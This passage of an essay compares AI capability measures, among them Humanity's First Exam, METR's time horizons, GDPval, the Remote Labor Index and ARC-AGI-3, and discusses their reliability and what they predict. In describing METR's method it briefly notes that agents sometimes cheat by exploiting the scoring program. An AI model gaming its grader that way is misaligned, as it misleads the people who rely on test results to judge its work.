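NeuroCognition also shows that the ranking of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 on abstract reasoning depends on the answer format. On the same matrix problems, written as symbols, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% and GPT-5 scored 54% when both chose from eight answers. When they had to write the answer themselves, GPT-5 led by 60.5% to 38.5%. Presenting a task only in pictures caused larger drops. On one version of the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from images alone and 0.99 when it also received the same information as text.

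### Easy questions asked more than once

One of those models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version of the box search, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three identical runs. With that much variation, the average is a poor guide to any single run and doesn't show whether anyone could rely on the model for the task.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that Google researchers built around that question and released on 24 November 2026. The benchmark has 544 elementary prompts in 20 categories, such as simple arithmetic, counting objects and following instructions. In one, the model sees a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three close variants. Models answer in a single turn without tools, so no harness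 affects the result.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best were correct on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and each succeeded at least once in every family. When the team required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants, the five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the model that scored 92.4%. Weaker models did far worse, and one had an 80-point gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently.

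Part of the gap for the best models is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row only 61% of the time. A consistency score in the eighties can therefore result from an error rate of 2% to 4% rather than a separate defect, but consistency is the measure that matters to someone who uses the model all day.

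Models fail more often on the exam than they would on easy questions in general. The team kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and it looked for failures that would strike people as absurd. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. Some of that progress may come from the selection, because newer models face questions chosen for older models' mistakes.

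Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helps much less with perception than with text. ARC-AGI may not test this weakness, because models usually receive its grids as text or numbers. A model can work out the rule of a difficult puzzle and still misread a sign. The exam has no questions on structural analogies, the category closest to ARC-AGI, so it can't show how consistently models solve such puzzles.

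### How the measures compare

The table applies the five conditions to each measure, with ARC-AGI-3 included for comparison.

| Measure | Novelty | Breadth | Comparability | Reliability | Added prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | depends on the tests graders choose | strong, though the weights are arbitrary | weak, since graders may differ | not part of the score | not claimed for automation |
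| ADeLe | weak, since it uses existing questions | strong for text | good, with fixed scales | not addressed | partial, for individual answers |
| NeuroCognition | partial, with some newly generated items | narrow, with three abilities | weak, since formats change rankings | measured, and poor on images | not shown beyond release date |
| Humanity's First Exam | good at launch, with about 80% of prompts hidden | based on observed failures, not on a theory | good, with no tools or harness | its main purpose | not its aim |
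| ARC-AGI-3 | hidden games in a known format | narrow, with one kind of game | weak across harnesses | one run per setting | not shown |

Testers could fill some of the gaps by borrowing each other's methods. ARC Prize could run each model several times on the hidden games and on slightly altered versions of them, as Kelly and colleagues did with their questions. Hendrycks and colleagues' graders could use ADeLe's scales to set the difficulty of their tasks, making different graders' totals easier to compare.

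It is harder to show that an abstract reasoning score improves predictions, because testers need results from outside their own tests. They could register forecasts in advance, as suggested earlier for ARC-AGI-3, but base them on a whole profile that includes an ARC-AGI score. If the forecasts were worse without that score, that would be direct evidence that abstract reasoning tests provide information about general capability that other tests don't.

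## What tests of real work and open-ended tasks would have to show

Some researchers prefer to judge AI systems by the work they get done instead of looking for underlying abilities. They measure the length of the programming tasks a system can finish, ask professionals to compare its work with another professional's, or give it a research question with no known answer. These tests are closer than puzzles to what most people care about. But the results also depend on how the system was prepared, what tools it has and how much the testers spend on it. A system could do well in many jobs and still be unable to learn one that nobody had prepared it for.

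### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. The measure translates them into human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours.
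2. An AI agent, which is a model plus software that gives it tools, attempts every task six times.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, for example by exploiting the scoring program, and correct those scores.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve has this form:

> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(slope × number of doublings above the horizon))

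A four-hour task is one doubling above a two-hour horizon, and a one-hour task is one doubling below it, which counts as −1. With a two-hour horizon and an invented slope of 0.6, the curve gives:

| Human time for the task | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The 50% horizon is two hours by construction. The same curve crosses 80% at about 24 minutes, so this agent's 80% horizon is a fifth as long. The shorter figure is more relevant to anyone who needs dependable work.

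A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

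### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent mostly fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent solves 60% of the 16-hour tasks and the suite has nothing longer. The 50% point then has to be extrapolated, and the result depends on the slope of the success curve. It is 26 hours with a slope of 0.6 and 65 hours with a slope of 0.2.

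Something like this happened with Claude Opus 4.6. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration early in 2026 could therefore have been a statistical artefact.

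The human times are uncertain for shorter tasks too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. METR counts only successful human attempts, so a task that most people fail can look shorter than it should. Allowing for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, because those tasks would then look too short. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

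METR uses the time a task takes humans as a measure of its difficulty for AI, but this may not be a good measure. Gary Marcus calls the premise flawed in *The latest AI scaling graph*, although he praises the care that went into the tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested it on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. At most task lengths, difficulty for AI rose with length roughly as METR assumes, but it barely rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR estimates that the horizon rose from about four minutes with GPT-4 to 40 minutes with o1, mostly within that easier range, so its chart probably makes this progress look more impressive than it was.

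### What the software tasks leave out

METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends in these fields but very different time horizons, so a horizon measured on software tasks can't be applied to other kinds of work. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

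The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of the differences. A program scores every task, which rules out work that calls for taste or judgement. Agents don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, they rarely have to ration a scarce resource, and their mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. His conclusion is too strong, because plenty of programming consists of well-specified tasks. But METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

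AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own offices. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The averages hide large differences between kinds of work:

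| Work inside OpenAI | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

All four belong to the same field, and OpenAI had good reason to want its agents to do them well. A system with the breadth of a skilled employee should vary less. OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so the rise since March may not be due only to growing ability.

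Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates that extend METR's chart using models' ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the field well may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap. Some of that could come from errors in the extrapolation, since Naam isn't comparing the office figures with measured horizons of the same models. The rest would come from agents doing worse on messy work.

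### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two tests from autumn 2025 sample paid work far beyond software. OpenAI's GDPval covers well-paid occupations, done mainly at a computer, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own jobs. A nurse's task might be to assess a patient's records, and an engineer's might be to produce a design. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

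The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from projects that freelancers had sold to clients, such as animations, architectural plans and small games. Human evaluators see the brief, the freelancer's work and the AI's work, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
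| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects |
| Average human time | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
| Best system at launch | Claude Opus 4.1 | Manus, a commercial agent |
| Result at launch | matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons | acceptable work on 2.5% of projects |

The two results came out within weeks of each other, but a reader could have drawn opposite conclusions from them. The freelance projects were longer, and many required video, sound or three-dimensional models, which the systems of that time handled badly. Scores on "real work" therefore depend on which tasks the tester samples. Reports and spreadsheets produce high scores and animation produces low ones, so a test limited to either kind of work doesn't measure generality.

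Both launch results describe models that are now more than a year old. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons. Newer results are harder to compare with that figure. According to Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the launch charts for GPT-6.2 include an internal second version of GDPval. Artificial Analysis runs its own version and rates models with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. Elo ratings show which of two models does better work, but not how often either would satisfy an employer.

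An employer's own standard is a tougher test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index, which had both scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3. One small research organisation is a narrow sample of employers, and the result doesn't show whether the models had improved since the summer. But it does show that a model can master the ARC-AGI-3 games and still be unable to step into an ordinary office job.

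### Predicting work scores from other tests

In the leaderboard data that Zhu analysed, the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. That correlation should be weaker if tests of paid work measure something that other benchmarks miss. The abilities that help a model with exams may also help it at work. Or the work benchmarks may resemble exams too closely, because each task comes with a clear brief and all the documents needed.

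EconEvals (Wan and colleagues, 2026) is a set of benchmarks for particular occupations. Zhu reports that Wan and colleagues compared how well these benchmarks and general ones predicted GDPval scores. The occupational benchmarks did better or tied in most comparisons, as one would expect if skill at a job is partly specific to that job.

The evidence is thin because the comparison covered only ten models. With that sample, a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.95, so a small difference between two benchmarks' correlations could easily be chance. The outcome being predicted, GDPval, is also a benchmark. A test can predict GDPval scores well and still predict poorly whether a manager would keep using the model after a month.

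No one seems to have tested yet whether ARC-AGI scores predict how well models do paid work. The analysis would take little effort, since ARC Prize has scores for dozens of models and many of them also have results on work benchmarks.

### Work without an answer key

Open-ended tasks are a different challenge because nobody can write down the right answer in advance. In November 2026, METR added some to its suite, along with much longer software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of them. In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at grading philosophical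 arguments. Meanwhile, some abilities kept improving exponentially on tasks that a program can check.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve models, is a plausible cause of this pattern. The model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works well when a program can check the answer within seconds, as with code or mathematics. A program can check ARC-AGI-3 results this way too. Reinforcement learning works badly for choosing a research direction, where success may take a year to become clear.

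Research trials support the same conclusion. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which they gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate. Researchers who have already answered a question may also undervalue a different approach, though they are the people best placed to notice a result that lacks substance.

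The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, METR's measure for open-ended research. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. METR applied the measure to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved no real gain. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. The contest's organiser thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original. These models are older than Astra, and METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

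OpenAI staff describe a similar division of labour, according to the iXBT report. They credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one specialist said an agent had suggested important ones.

ARC-AGI-3's games are supposed to test goal-setting, and GPT-6.2 finished every level. Yet Zvi writes that the model, which solves extremely hard problems, has extreme difficulty working out what the user wants, and many users say it misjudges their aims. His evidence is mostly such reports, which overrepresent people with complaints. Even so, a model's ability to guess the single goal of a designed game seems to be a poor guide to its ability to guess what a person has in mind.

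### Marcus's bet and the next ARC-AGI

Marcus put a list of tasks on record before most of these models existed. At the end of 2024 he bet the policy researcher Miles Brundage that by the end of 2027 AI would not be able to do eight of these ten things:

- follow a new film well enough to explain its characters, conflicts and jokes
- do the same for a new novel
- write accurate biographies and obituaries
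- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn any written mathematical proof into a form that software can check

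Forrester's complaint about superintelligence is fair for the three prizes. Hardly anyone could win them, so failing to win one is no evidence that a system lacks ordinary human generality. Yet passing requires eight of the ten tasks, so an AI that completes the other seven must still win a prize. The video-game task is the closest to ARC-AGI-3, but commercial games demand much more than ARC Prize's small grids. The list covers a wider range than any benchmark discussed so far, but it is also public and fixed, so developers could work through it one item at a time.

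The next version of ARC-AGI may also move in this direction, towards open-ended innovation or recursive self-improvement. ARC Prize named those two subjects in its post on Astra but gave no format or launch date. In October, ARC Prize (2026) held a research summit with MIT that included a speaker known for work on open-ended AI and novelty search, a method that rewards a program for doing something new instead of for approaching a goal. Including that speaker fits the stated interest but doesn't commit ARC Prize to either subject.

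Testing innovation or self-improvement would make the foundation's tests less clean than they are now. A test of innovation needs judges, because an answer key can't contain a truly new result. A test of self-improvement has to separate the AI's contribution from everything else that speeds up research. Naam's account of Anthropic illustrates the problem. METR estimated that the company's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research had probably caused most of the acceleration by October 2026. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

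### Coverage or generality

A system can score high on a work test because it learns new jobs easily or because its developer prepared it for each job on the test. GDPval covers 44 occupations, and a large company can afford practice material for all of them. The company can also raise the system's score by spending more on tools and computing. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 of agent time a day in October, at the company's public prices, and the heaviest tenth used around $23,000. If a work test leaves out cost, a system can get credit for a task that a person would do more cheaply.

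AI may transform the economy by doing many existing tasks, even if it can't learn new ones by itself. Suppose that an accounting office has 100 recurring tasks and a software company trains a model on 90 of them. The office saves the labour on those 90 whether or not the model could have learned the other ten by itself. If developers did this for every large occupation, they could profoundly change employment and growth without building anything that meets Chollet's definition of intelligence. For forecasting wages, the first thing to consider is therefore how many tasks models can do.

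A general system differs from one that only covers known tasks in how it handles changes in the work, such as new tax rules, different office software, or a client request nobody has seen before. The system limited to known tasks needs new training each time, which somebody has to pay for, while a general one would pick up the change roughly as a competent employee does.

Withholding whole occupations from training would tell the two apart. An outside auditor could draw the occupations at random before training begins. The developer would then leave out all practice tasks, simulated software and grading guides for them, while training on the other occupations as usual. The general web text would stay in, since people also start a new job knowing something about the world. Two invented results show what to look for:

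| | Before job training | After, trained occupations | After, withheld occupations | Share of the gain that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly general | 40% | 80% | 72% | 80% |
| Mostly coverage | 40% | 80% | 44% | 10% |

The two models would look identical on an ordinary work test, because each would score 80%. The experiment would have to withhold related occupations from training together, because practice at bookkeeping would help with auditing. As with training a model without grid puzzles, only developers could run the experiment on commercial models, though they might limit it to the later stages of training.

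An outside organisation could run a version of this test that compares AI with people. It could write new office software that no model has been trained on, then give an AI system and newly hired staff the same manual and a week of practice. It would record how quickly each improves and at what cost, including the cost of mistakes. This would come close to measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, but on work that somebody might pay for.

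Such experiments would also be a fair test of abstract reasoning benchmarks. If ARC-AGI measures the ability to learn unfamiliar things, a model's score should help predict its results in the withheld occupations, beyond what its results in the trained ones already predict. If the score predicts results only in the trained occupations, it probably reflects how much the model's developer invested.
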